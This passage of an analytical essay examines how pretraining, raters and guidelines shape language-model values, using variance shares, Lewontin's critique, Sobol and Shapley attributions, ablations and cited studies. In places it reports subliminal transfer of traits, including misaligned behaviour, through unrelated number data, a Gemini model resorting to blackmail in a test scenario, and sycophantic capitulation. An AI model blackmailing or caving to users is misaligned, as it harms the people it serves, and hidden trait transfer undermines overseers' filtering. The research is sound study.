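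Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, in all eight combinations. Most of the change in the models' value weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, whatever the dataset and algorithm. Both models gave information more weight when trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels emphasise truthfulness and instruction-following, than when trained on HH-RLHF, which stresses harmlessness. They conclude that feedback shifts the path set by the base model but doesn't make the two models' paths converge.

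The effects of the base model and the dataset on the weight given to information look roughly additive, since the dataset moves both base models in the same direction and the difference between them persists. This is the best evidence for additivity among these studies, although Murthy and colleagues report no test of whether the shifts were equal in size.

The results were different for their other main measure, the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 is pure information. PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7, while DPO brought Qwen close to 1 with both datasets and left Llama more balanced. The difference between the base models therefore depended on the algorithm.

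The PPO runs are also weaker evidence about raters than they seem. All of them used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, which is one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues examined. Its developers built it on Llama 3 and trained it partly on the same two datasets. In these runs the dataset supplied the responses for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, but ArmoRM did the scoring in every run. Swapping the dataset therefore changed less than swapping the rater pool would have, and Qwen learned from a reward model built on another family's pretrained model. This may help explain why PPO made the models more alike.

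### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case, in which the content of the training data seemed unrelated to what the model learned. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "cat". Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*.

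They attribute this to the teacher and student sharing their starting weights. Under suitable conditions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Transfer failed between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that the shared start was necessary. If so, training on the same list of numbers would pass on a love of cats only to a network that shares the teacher's starting weights.

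*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the effects of initial weights, pretraining text and the order of that text, which "the same model" combines. It used versions of two families of small open models, Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion), that differ in these respects. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among those that did.

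| Teacher and student | Share of students above all controls | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
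| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in every condition, so the teacher and student don't need to start from the same model. But transfer was far stronger when they were the same model. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from sampled numbers, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

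Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in the same model's pretraining. Transfer strength was close to the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, with a correction for how close the two points were. This formula accounted for 90–97% of the variation in held-out pairs. Much of the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, where a product becomes a sum, but in percentage points the same teacher still has a large effect on one student and almost none on another.

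Researchers disagree about how much this matters for ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Transfer peaked at intermediate sizes of the add-on and vanished when they retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the training system prompt and in 12.9% when it used no system prompt. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

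Tang and colleagues did get transfer while retraining all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex message, "AI is superior to humans". Most of these experiments involve favourite animals, trees and colours, which are very different from stances on abortion, although Cloud and colleagues also reported that number lists can transmit misaligned behaviour. For model values, subliminal learning supports the claim that identical data can have different effects on different networks more strongly than the claim that number lists spread political opinions.

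### Whether more data removes the inheritance

Christian and colleagues found that about 100,000 comparisons nearly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so one could object that a company with millions of them might remove whatever its model inherited from pretraining. The two-feature calculation supports this up to a point, because the network's strengths $a$ and $b$ drop out as $k$ grows.

But only comparisons that separate the features add to $k$. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF barely differ in stance. A developer could collect ten times as many such pairs and still have few that show whether raters chose a response for its stance or its tone. The 100,000 figure also applies only to two groups of words and one pair of base models, and Qwen's gap was still open at that amount.

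Adding data can even strengthen the transfer of hidden preferences from one model to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) expected that restricting how far a model can change would limit this transfer, but they found that both the restriction and additional data strengthened it. They suggest that both push the student model towards simpler solutions, which carry the hidden preference with them. Preference comparisons written by people are a different kind of data, so this result doesn't predict what would happen to a reward model, but it does show that more data doesn't always reduce transfer.

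Which responses raters compare matters, as well as how many. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the responses that raters had compared. Having raters compare the trained policy's own responses would probably reduce this disagreement, while more comparisons of the original responses would do little.

Suppose a developer collected enough separating comparisons to make every reward model score responses the same way, whatever its base model. The policy would still start from a pretrained network, so the log-odds formula would still have a pretraining term. But the reward term would no longer depend on the base model, which would remove one obstacle to adding the two terms on the log-odds scale. For Llama and Gemma, and for words like "freedom" and "love", making the scores match may take little more than 100,000 comparisons.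 It could take far more for stances that the usual datasets seldom contrast, such as opposition to abortion.

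## What variance shares do and do not show

Analysis of variance (ANOVA), the usual way to divide credit among pretraining, raters and guidelines, gives shares that add up to 100% even when these factors interact. It assigns the differences among models to the factors that vary, and each part, as a fraction of the whole, is a *variance share*. The method works most cleanly on a fully crossed design, in which researchers train a model for every combination of options. The eight invented models form such a design.

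### Seven shares from eight models

The eight results average 32.75%. ANOVA squares each result's difference from this mean, so that positive and negative differences don't cancel, and adds up the squares. The total is 8,957.5, and dividing by eight gives a variance of about 1,120.

The models on base A average 5.5% and those on base B average 60%, so both averages are 27.25 points from the overall mean. The base model therefore accounts for 8 × 27.25² = 5,940.5 of the total sum of squares, or 66%. Models trained with the two rater pools average 21.25% and 44.25%, so the rater pool accounts for 12%. Models trained with the two sets of guidelines average 27.75% and 37.75%, so the guidelines account for 2%.

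Interactions are the part of the results that these main effects don't predict. If the effects of base model and pool were additive, the two models with base B and pool 2 would average 32.75 + 27.25 + 11.5 = 71.5%. They average 82%, which is 10.5 points higher. The other three combinations of base model and pool also differ from the additive prediction by 10.5 points, either above or below, so this interaction contributes 8 × 10.5² = 882 to the sum of squares. The three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for the main effects and the two-way interactions.

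| Source of differences | Distance from prediction (points) | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.25 | 5,940.5 | 66.3% |
| Rater pool | 11.5 | 1,058 | 11.8% |
| Guidelines | 5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Base model × pool | 10.5 | 882 | 9.8% |
| Base model × guidelines | 5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| Pool × guidelines | 6.75 | 364.5 | 4.1% |
| All three | 6.25 | 312.5 | 3.5% |

Any eight numbers in this design can be split the same way, so shares that add up to 100% are not evidence that the causes are additive. A real study would need several seeds for each combination. With only one run each, chance differences between runs would affect all seven shares, and nobody could tell a three-way interaction of 3.5% from noise.

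### The same rule with one base model

If the researcher had trained only the four models on base B, the rater pool's share would have been 64%, the guidelines' 13% and their interaction's 22%. The raters' share would have risen from 12% to 64%, even though the four results and the rule that produced them were the same. Much of the rise comes from removing the large gap between the base models from the total variance. Base A, which hardly responds to raters, also no longer dilutes their average effect.

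With base A alone, the raters' share is about 72%, calculated from unrounded results. Changing the rater pool moves base A by about 2 points on average and base B by 44. The raters therefore get a larger share on base A, where they make almost no difference. A share describes the set of models in the study and doesn't measure how strong a cause is.

### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this dispute long before language models existed. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences, and many people took a high heritability to mean that changing the environment would have little effect on the trait. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that this confuses analyzing variance with analyzing causes.

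Lewontin's argument starts with causes that work jointly. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is no way to work out how much of the wall each man built. In the same way, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a person's height come from genes.

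Researchers avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation around the population's average goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this changes the object of study. ANOVA measures every effect in units of the trait, so it can't distinguish a population whose environments barely vary from one whose members barely respond to large environmental differences. For models, a 2% share for guidelines could mean that the two documents have much the same content, or that raters ignore large differences between them. In the worked table, the share is small for a third reason, which is that the specific guideline's effects of +46 and −6 points on base B partly cancel in the average.

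The averages used to calculate variance shares depend on the population. A genotype's average covers the environments its carriers live in, so a different mix gives different shares. If nine-tenths of the models in the worked example used base B, with pools and guidelines still balanced, the base model's share would be 28% instead of 66%, even though every result in the table would be the same.

Lewontin concludes from this that the separation of causes is an illusion, because the genetic share depends on the distribution of environments and the environmental share depends on the distribution of genotypes. Removing a source of variation can therefore increase the total variance. In the worked table, the variance would fall from 1,120 to 545 if every model learned from pool 1, but rise to 1,430 if every model learned from pool 2.

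Predicting what a change would do requires what geneticists call the *norm of reaction*, which lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The worked table is a norm of reaction for eight combinations. Lewontin says ANOVA recovers the causal relationships only when effects are perfectly or almost perfectly additive. He warns against inferring additivity from a small measured interaction, because a study usually covers a narrow range of conditions. Someone who studied only base A could easily make this mistake.

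Even if the effects are additive, so that each is the same size whatever the other factors are, their variance shares depend on which base models, raters and guidelines a study includes. Adding a third, more extreme base model would raise the base model's share and lower the raters' share without changing the raters' effect.

### What the defenders save

Philosophers of biology have since defended a limited causal reading of heritability. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) uses an invented population of plants with two genotypes grown at three temperatures. When the effects are additive and the genotypes are spread evenly across temperatures, heritability is 60%, and giving every plant the same genotype, whichever one it is, reduces the variance in height by the same 60%. Under these conditions, heritability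 is the proportion of variance that eliminating genetic differences would remove.

In the next version of the example, genotype and temperature interact in their effect on height. Heritability is now 50%, but giving every plant one genotype cuts the variance by 34%, and giving every plant the other cuts it by 66%. The 50% is only the average of these two results.

The same is true of the worked table. The base model's share of 66% is the average of a 99.9% reduction when every model uses base A and a 33% reduction when every model uses base B. The raters' 12% averages a 51% reduction with pool 1 and a 28% increase with pool 2. So a variance share measures a causal effect, namely how much the variance would fall, on average, if a developer picked one of the options at random and used it for every model. This is an odd effect to measure, because companies choose their raters and base models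 deliberately.

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends the weaker claim that a heritability above zero makes it more probable that genetic differences cause differences in the trait. He answers the objection that heritability is local by arguing that a relationship can be causal in one population even if it doesn't hold in others. We know that sugar consumption causes diabetes, for example, though nobody has studied its effect under every possible condition. How far a variance share generalises is an empirical question, and we can know that something is a cause without knowing the mechanism.

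These replies are reasonable, but they help less with language models. Egeland sets aside large interactions and large correlations between genes and environment, and argues that researchers have replicated few interactions for human traits. In language models, the experiments on candidate sets and on reward models found large interactions. Lu and Bourrat defend local shares as descriptions of the variation that exists in a population. Biologists can observe the mix of genotypes in a plant population, but in a training experiment researchers choose the mix themselves.

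Lewontin also noted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't grow up in several environments. Developers, however, can copy a base model and train each copy with different raters. They can then publish the whole table of results, and variance shares add little to it.

With several seeds per combination, a simple analysis of variance (ANOVA) can test additivity by checking whether an interaction is larger than chance would produce, so Lewontin goes too far when he says that it "has no use at all". His criticism applies to using variance shares as measures of causal strength. Northcott, who reinforced the critique more than thirty years later, also considers ANOVA unsuitable for that purpose.

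### Reporting the interactions

A researcher who wants to publish shares anyway can at least keep the interactions visible. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, give two numbers for each factor $X_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $X_{\sim i}$ is all the factors except $X_i$. The *first-order* share $S_i$ is the main-effect share from the ANOVA. The *total-order* share $S_i^T$ adds the shares of all interactions involving $X_i$, and equals the average variance among models that differ only in $X_i$, divided by the total variance.

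The rater pools give four such pairs of models, with results of 4% and 7%, 5% and 6%, 15% and 85%, and 61% and 79%. The variances within these pairs are 2.25, 0.25, 1,225 and 81, and they average 327, which is 29% of 1,120.

| | All eight models, first-order | All eight models, total-order | Base B only, first-order | Base B only, total-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 82% | – | – |
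| Rater pool | 12% | 29% | 64% | 87% |
| Guidelines | 2% | 12% | 13% | 36% |

For all eight models, the first-order shares add up to 80% and the total-order shares to 123%, so neither set divides the total variance among the factors. The total-order shares add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every factor involved in it.

If a factor's total-order share is near zero, a developer can ignore it, at least for the combinations in the study. A first-order share near zero, like the guidelines' 2%, isn't enough to justify this, because the factor's effects may cancel across raters and base models.

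Sobol shares describe only the chosen set of models, as the columns for base B show. They are based on squared effects, so they don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. They also depend on the outcome's scale. If the outcome is in log-odds instead of percentages, the base model's first-order share rises from 66% to 74%, while the raters' stays at 12%.

### Fixed and random factors

The meaning of a variance share also depends on whether the factor is fixed or random. A factor is *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the options tested, such as two sets of guidelines that a company is choosing between. It is *random* if the options are a sample from a larger population, such as a few of the rater pools a company might hire, and the aim is to estimate how much the outcome varies across that whole population.

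Two rater pools are too few to estimate how much the effects of rater pools vary. If those effects are normally distributed and there is no other noise, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from two pools runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. With ten pools, it runs from about half to just over three times the estimate.

On base B, the specific guideline raises the result by 46 points with pool 1 and lowers it by 6 with pool 2, an average gain of 20. If the question is only about these two pools, running more seeds can make that average as precise as we like. If the question is whether the guideline works with raters in general, the pools are a sample of two, and the standard error of the average is 26 points. Adding more pools would reduce that error, but running more seeds wouldn't reduce it much.

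Base models are awkward to treat as a random effect because nobody samples them from a defined population. A study that compares Llama with Gemma supports conclusions about those models, but extending the conclusions to other companies' base models is a guess.

### Why released models can't be decomposed

Training a model for every combination of pretraining text, raters and guidelines is expensive. Analysing models that companies have already released costs less, but all three factors change together from one company to the next, so their effects are hard to separate.

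Suppose one company releases the worked example's model with base A, the vague guideline and pool 1, and another releases the one with base B, the specific guideline and pool 2. The first takes the stance in 4% of its answers and the second in 79%. For an observer who sees only these two models, pretraining, raters and guidelines would each explain the 75-point gap equally well. Adding more companies doesn't help if each has a different base model, guideline and rater pool, because the three factors then always change together.

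In genetics, genotype and environment usually overlap only partly. When Lu and Bourrat spread the two genotypes in their additive example unevenly across temperatures, the genetic and environmental parts no longer add up to the total variance, because about 8% of it belongs to the association between genotype and temperature. No one can say which factor should get that part without knowing what caused the association.

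The association can also be credited to the wrong cause. Egeland describes a thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and others about a society that denies education to children with red hair. Genes for red hair would predict low test scores there, so a heritability estimate would count the effect of discrimination as genetic. Something similar could happen with models, because companies respond to how their models behave, as OpenAI does when it revises its Model Spec. If a company writes guidelines against lecturing because its base model tends to lecture users, base model and guidelines will be correlated across companies, and their effects will partly hide each other.

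Open models help somewhat, because independent developers can build on the same Llama or Gemma model. But these developers choose their own preference data and training methods, and often document them poorly.

### Reading the 27% figure

The best-known share of this kind comes from a comparison of open reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every token in the vocabularies of the ten released Llama- and Gemma-based models as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt. They calculated Kendall's $\tau$ for the 45 pairs of models, which measures how similarly two models rank the same tokens.

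In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings are to the base model. This doesn't mean that 27% of a reward model's values come from pretraining. Nor can the other 73% be attributed to raters and guidelines, because the analysis included no measure of either. Its other factors were the developer, the number of parameters and the model's place on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

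These factors overlap heavily. The three Gemma models with 27 billion parameters placed 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, the six Llama models, all smaller, placed between 10th and 20th, and the small Gemma model placed 31st. Each factor was significantly related to the similarity of rankings when tested alone. When Christian and colleagues put all four into one regression, leaderboard place accounted for nearly all of the effect, and base model was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The best-fitting regression contained leaderboard place (coefficient 0.69) and base model (coefficient 0.05), which together explained 80% of the variance.

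Christian and colleagues read this as a sign that the base model matters beyond leaderboard performance, but a marginal result is weak evidence for that. The coefficient of 0.05 may also leave out some of the base model's real influence, because it controls for leaderboard place and a stronger base model probably helps a reward model climb the leaderboard. The 27% may include effects of size and training method.

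Each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary regression overstates how certain the results are. The 27% may also be too high. The regression used the flattened table of correlations, and if that table included each model's comparison with itself, where the correlation and all four similarity measures are at their maximum, those entries would have inflated every estimate.

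The rankings also cover far more than values, including fragments of computer code and pieces of words. One Llama-based model gave many of its lowest scores to code. Two models could rank most of the vocabulary differently because they score code differently, while still ranking "freedom" and "love" similarly.

A matched pair among the same ten models is more informative about causes. One developer built reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same preference data. The Gemma model's highest-scoring token was "LOVE" and the Llama model's was "freedom". This is only one pair, and the models also differ in size, but the preference data alone can't explain the difference. Christian and colleagues later reproduced this contrast in their controlled training runs.

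The 27% supports the modest claim that, among these ten reward models, those from the same family tended to rank tokens more alike, which was a good reason to run the controlled experiment. Like any variance share, it depends on which models the researchers selected. If all ten had come from a single base model, the share attributed to the base model would have been zero, however much its pretraining had shaped their scores.

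## What removing one ingredient measures

Unlike variance shares, which describe a set of models, an *ablation* concerns a single model. A researcher removes or replaces one ingredient of its training, trains it again and measures what changes. The measured effect depends on what takes the ingredient's place, because something else always replaces pretraining, raters or guidelines. If a model takes a stance in 79% of its answers with an ingredient and in 61% without it, the 18-point difference is the effect of that ingredient relative to its replacement.

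### What fills the gap

A network without pretraining has random weights and writes random strings of tokens, so raters would have nothing to compare. Removing pretraining can therefore only mean starting from a different base model. If a developer removes the guidelines, the raters fall back on their own priors, as they do under the vague guideline in the worked table. If a developer removes the raters, the labels for the comparisons have to come from a random number generator, another rater pool or an AI judge.

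Take the model with base B, pool 2 and the specific guideline, which takes the stance in 79% of its answers. The rule behind the worked table gives these results when a researcher replaces one ingredient:

| Ingredient | Replacement | New result | Apparent contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base B | Base A, which starts at 5% | 6% | 73 |
| Base B | A base model that starts at 20% | 38% | 41 |
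| Pool 2 | Pool 1 | 61% | 18 |
| Pool 2 | Random labels | 50% | 29 |
| Pool 2 | An AI judge that follows the guideline exactly | 76% | 3 |
| Specific guideline | Vague guideline | 85% | −6 |

Pool 2 contributes 3, 18 or 29 points, depending on who or what labels the data instead. Random labels favour neither answer, so the leaning is 0 and the model stays at base B's original 50%. They also don't depend on the guideline, so this ablation removes two ingredients. The AI judge has the same leaning as the guideline, 4/3, which is close to pool 2's 1.5, so the 3 points measure how far pool 2 departs from the guideline's text. Each figure is correct for a developer considering that replacement, but none is the raters' contribution in general.

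What replaces a removed ingredient matters just as much in real training. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) studies why deleting bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove a bad trait. After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash tends to doubt that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. They kept the prompts the same and varied the teacher model that wrote the responses. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not with the responses in Olmo's own data.

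The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses on these prompts and Gemini's on all the others eliminated the date confusion, but deleting the 734 prompts hardly changed it. The 540 prompts whose responses involved role-play showed the same pattern for blackmail.

After the deletion, the model still learned the same habit with dates from the 9,266 other Gemini responses. The measured contribution of the 734 examples is therefore almost nothing when they are deleted but nearly everything when they are replaced. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and don't know why the traits survive deletion. A third trait, negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

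### The order of the changes

The result of an ablation also depends on which model it starts from. Suppose a company's old model has base A, pool 1 and the vague guideline (4%), its new model has base B, pool 2 and the specific guideline (79%), and the company wants to divide the 75-point difference among the three changes. Changing one ingredient of the old model at a time gives effects that add up to only 15 points, as in the worked example. Putting the old ingredients back into the new model one at a time gives contributions of 73 points for the base model, 18 for the raters and −6 for the guidelines, which add up to 85.

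Much of the difference arises only when several ingredients change together. Changing one ingredient at a time in the old model leaves out these joint effects, so that total falls below 75. Putting old ingredients back into the new model one at a time counts each joint effect once for every ingredient involved, so that total exceeds 75.

The company could also change the ingredients one after another until the old model has turned into the new one. The steps then always add up to 75, but there are six possible orders:

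| Order of changes | Base model | Raters | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, raters, guidelines | 11 | 70 | −6 |
| Base model, guidelines, raters | 11 | 18 | 46 |
| Raters, base model, guidelines | 78 | 3 | −6 |
| Raters, guidelines, base model | 73 | 3 | −1 |
| Guidelines, base model, raters | 56 | 18 | 1 |
| Guidelines, raters, base model | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 50.3 | 18.8 | 5.8 |

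Changing the raters accounts for 70 points if the company does it right after changing the base model, when pool 2 has real choices and no specific guideline restricts it, but for 3 points or fewer if the company is still using base A.

The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a coalition. For an ingredient $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ ingredients, the formula is

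$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of ingredients the company has already changed, and $v(S)$ is the result at that point. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the ingredients in $S$ change before $i$. For the guidelines, the formula gives $\tfrac13(1) + \tfrac16(46) + \tfrac16(-1) + \tfrac13(-6) = 5.8$.

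Shapley values add up to exactly 75 and don't depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that an ingredient that never changes anything gets zero and that two ingredients with interchangeable effects get equal amounts.

The average can still describe the individual effects poorly. It credits the guidelines with 5.8 points, although their effect isn't close to that in any order. Their credit also depends on the starting and final models. If the company had moved from pool 2 to pool 1 and made the same changes to base model and guidelines, the result would have gone from 7% to 61%, and the guidelines would have got 14.2 of the 54 points instead of 5.8 of the 75. Like variance shares, the averages contain less information than the table of results for all eight models. Calculating them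 requires training all eight, and a researcher who has done that can look up the effect of any swap directly.

### Checkpoints as a fixed order

Training eight models is expensive, so researchers often turn to *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. They measure the model's values $v$ before and after each stage and credit the stage with the difference:

$$v_{\text{final}} - v_{\text{base}} = (v_{\text{SFT}} - v_{\text{base}}) + (v_{\text{DPO}} - v_{\text{SFT}}) + (v_{\text{final}} - v_{\text{DPO}})$$

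The intermediate terms cancel, so the credits add up to the total change even if the stages interact. Bhatia and colleagues describe the method as decomposing each stage's contribution, and they concluded from such measurements that SFT generally establishes a model's values. The method is equivalent to reading one row of a table like the one above, with the order fixed by the developer.

Apart from chance, each difference is the causal effect of running the stage on the model that entered it, compared with stopping before it. It doesn't measure what the stage would do to another model, or how the finished model would differ if the developer skipped that stage and ran the later ones. Stages also don't correspond to single sources, since a DPO dataset combines candidate responses, raters' choices and whatever guidelines the raters followed.

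Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the same kind of training stage can have very different effects on output diversity. They measured diversity as how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Diversity limits what raters can choose between, though it doesn't measure values. Two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

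| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

DPO accounts for about a third of the diversity loss in Instruct but very little in Think, so someone who traced only Think would conclude that DPO is nearly harmless. Karouzos and colleagues think the effects differ mainly because Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove, although the DPO datasets also differed somewhat.

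The −38 for Instruct also depends on the comparison. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised this to 62%. That is 38 points below the base model but 24 points above the checkpoint the stage started from. Six other Olmo models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the diversity on average. Reinforcement learning reduced diversity more in these models than in either of the versions that had SFT first.

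Developers can also run the stages in a different order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions whose answers mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions. The models usually gave the larger group's answer more often than it appeared in the training data. Of the five training paths tested, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO produced the least exaggeration, while SFT followed by GRPO and then DPO was among the paths that produced more. They suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all alike, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

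In the worked table, all six orders end at 79%. But different orders of training stages produce different models, so Shapley values have no common total to divide.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the last training stage from finished models by scaling down the changes it had made to their weights. In models with two training stages, this switched 48–59% of the answers that matched the model's favoured party to the other party's answer if the last stage had reversed an earlier preference, but at most 1% if it had reinforced one. In models with three stages, the difference was smaller, at 21–57% against at most 6%. The effect can be near zero even if the last stage taught the model something, because earlier training had already taught the same thing.

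### Locating a change and explaining it

Three studies from 2026 trace where in training a model's behaviour comes from. They differ in how far they support the inference that the stage where most of the change happens causes the model's values.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked how the values of Olmo 3 Instruct changed during training. Their test, described in a longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, used 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. An AI judge scored how far Olmo's answers favoured each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking. The ranking changed most during Instruct's own SFT stage and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

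The researchers found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests. The apparent shift across many values is therefore largely one shift that the test counts many times. Reinforcement learning changed little, which they suspect is because Olmo's version rewarded only verifiable answers. That result is weak evidence about companies that use reinforcement learning with human preferences.

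Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples doesn't settle its cause either. After DPO, Olmo had learned to validate a user's psychosis. The most influential training example favoured complying over refusing, but the least influential one favoured refusing, and the researchers point out that every behaviour must have some most influential example. Finding it doesn't explain why the examples that favoured refusing didn't prevent the behaviour.

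A trace also covers only the behaviours somebody chose to measure. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes a tool that works without a list of behaviours to look for. The tool showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how easily 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models give in to a user. Each test item is a short moral story, for instance about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable") into the conversation, and the user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. Capitulation is how much more often the model reverses the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

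In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, capitulation jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when text containing instructions entered the training data late in pretraining. Later training moved it by about 15 points or less, down in Instruct and up in Think, so by this measure the behaviour comes from pretraining. Huang and Cai also recorded which stories made the model give in, and tested how well each checkpoint predicts the finished model's pattern, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (the finished model itself), the base model scores below 0.1, the SFT checkpoints score 0.53 for Instruct and 0.89 for Think, and the DPO checkpoints score above 0.9 for both, so by this second measure the behaviour comes from post-training.

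So which stage is responsible depends on whether we measure how much the model yields or in which stories it yields. These results don't hold for every model. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, capitulation stayed low until SFT, and in a larger Olmo 2 model most of the pattern across stories formed during reinforcement learning. A DPO checkpoint will also resemble the finished model if little happens afterwards, so its high score shows when the pattern was complete, not what produced it. Huang and Cai say that data, training objectives, duration and model size changed together, and that they locate changes without isolating a cause.

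A stage can also bring out something that earlier training had already formed. In a test of recalling information from earlier in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model failed 194 of 400 times before SFT and 58 times after it. Yet a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations was already 79% accurate on the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports these figures and notes that comparing the stages doesn't establish which one formed the underlying representation.

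Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports an ablation of the training stages after SFT. The researchers applied Gemini's SFT data to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages. The two sets of models scored much the same on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. This is good evidence that the later stages, as Google ran them, changed these properties little once SFT was done. The researchers warn against extending the claim to other model families or future Geminis.

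The title claims more than the experiment can show, because every model had SFT. The text credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT", and one commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked how the effect divides between the two. Another suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case a company with a stronger version would get a different result. Redundancy could also explain the match. If SFT and reinforcement learning each taught Gemini to refuse the same requests, removing either one alone would change nothing, and an ablation would measure no effect from either.

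Removing reinforcement learning from one model's training also doesn't necessarily remove the influence of reinforcement learning. The experiments with Olmo prompts showed that a student model can pick up date confusion and blackmail from the responses its teacher wrote. Google DeepMind's researchers note that once a teacher acquires a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, SFT can pass it on more easily. If the teacher behind Gemini's SFT data learned its behaviours from an earlier round of raters and rewards, the "SFT-only" models inherited the effects of those raters too.

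## Choosing the causal question: which steps are held fixed

An ablation can miss an influence that reaches the model by another route. For example, a teacher model's responses can pass on what the teacher learned from earlier raters. A *causal graph* shows these routes with an arrow from one factor to another wherever changing the first can change the second.

### The graph in words

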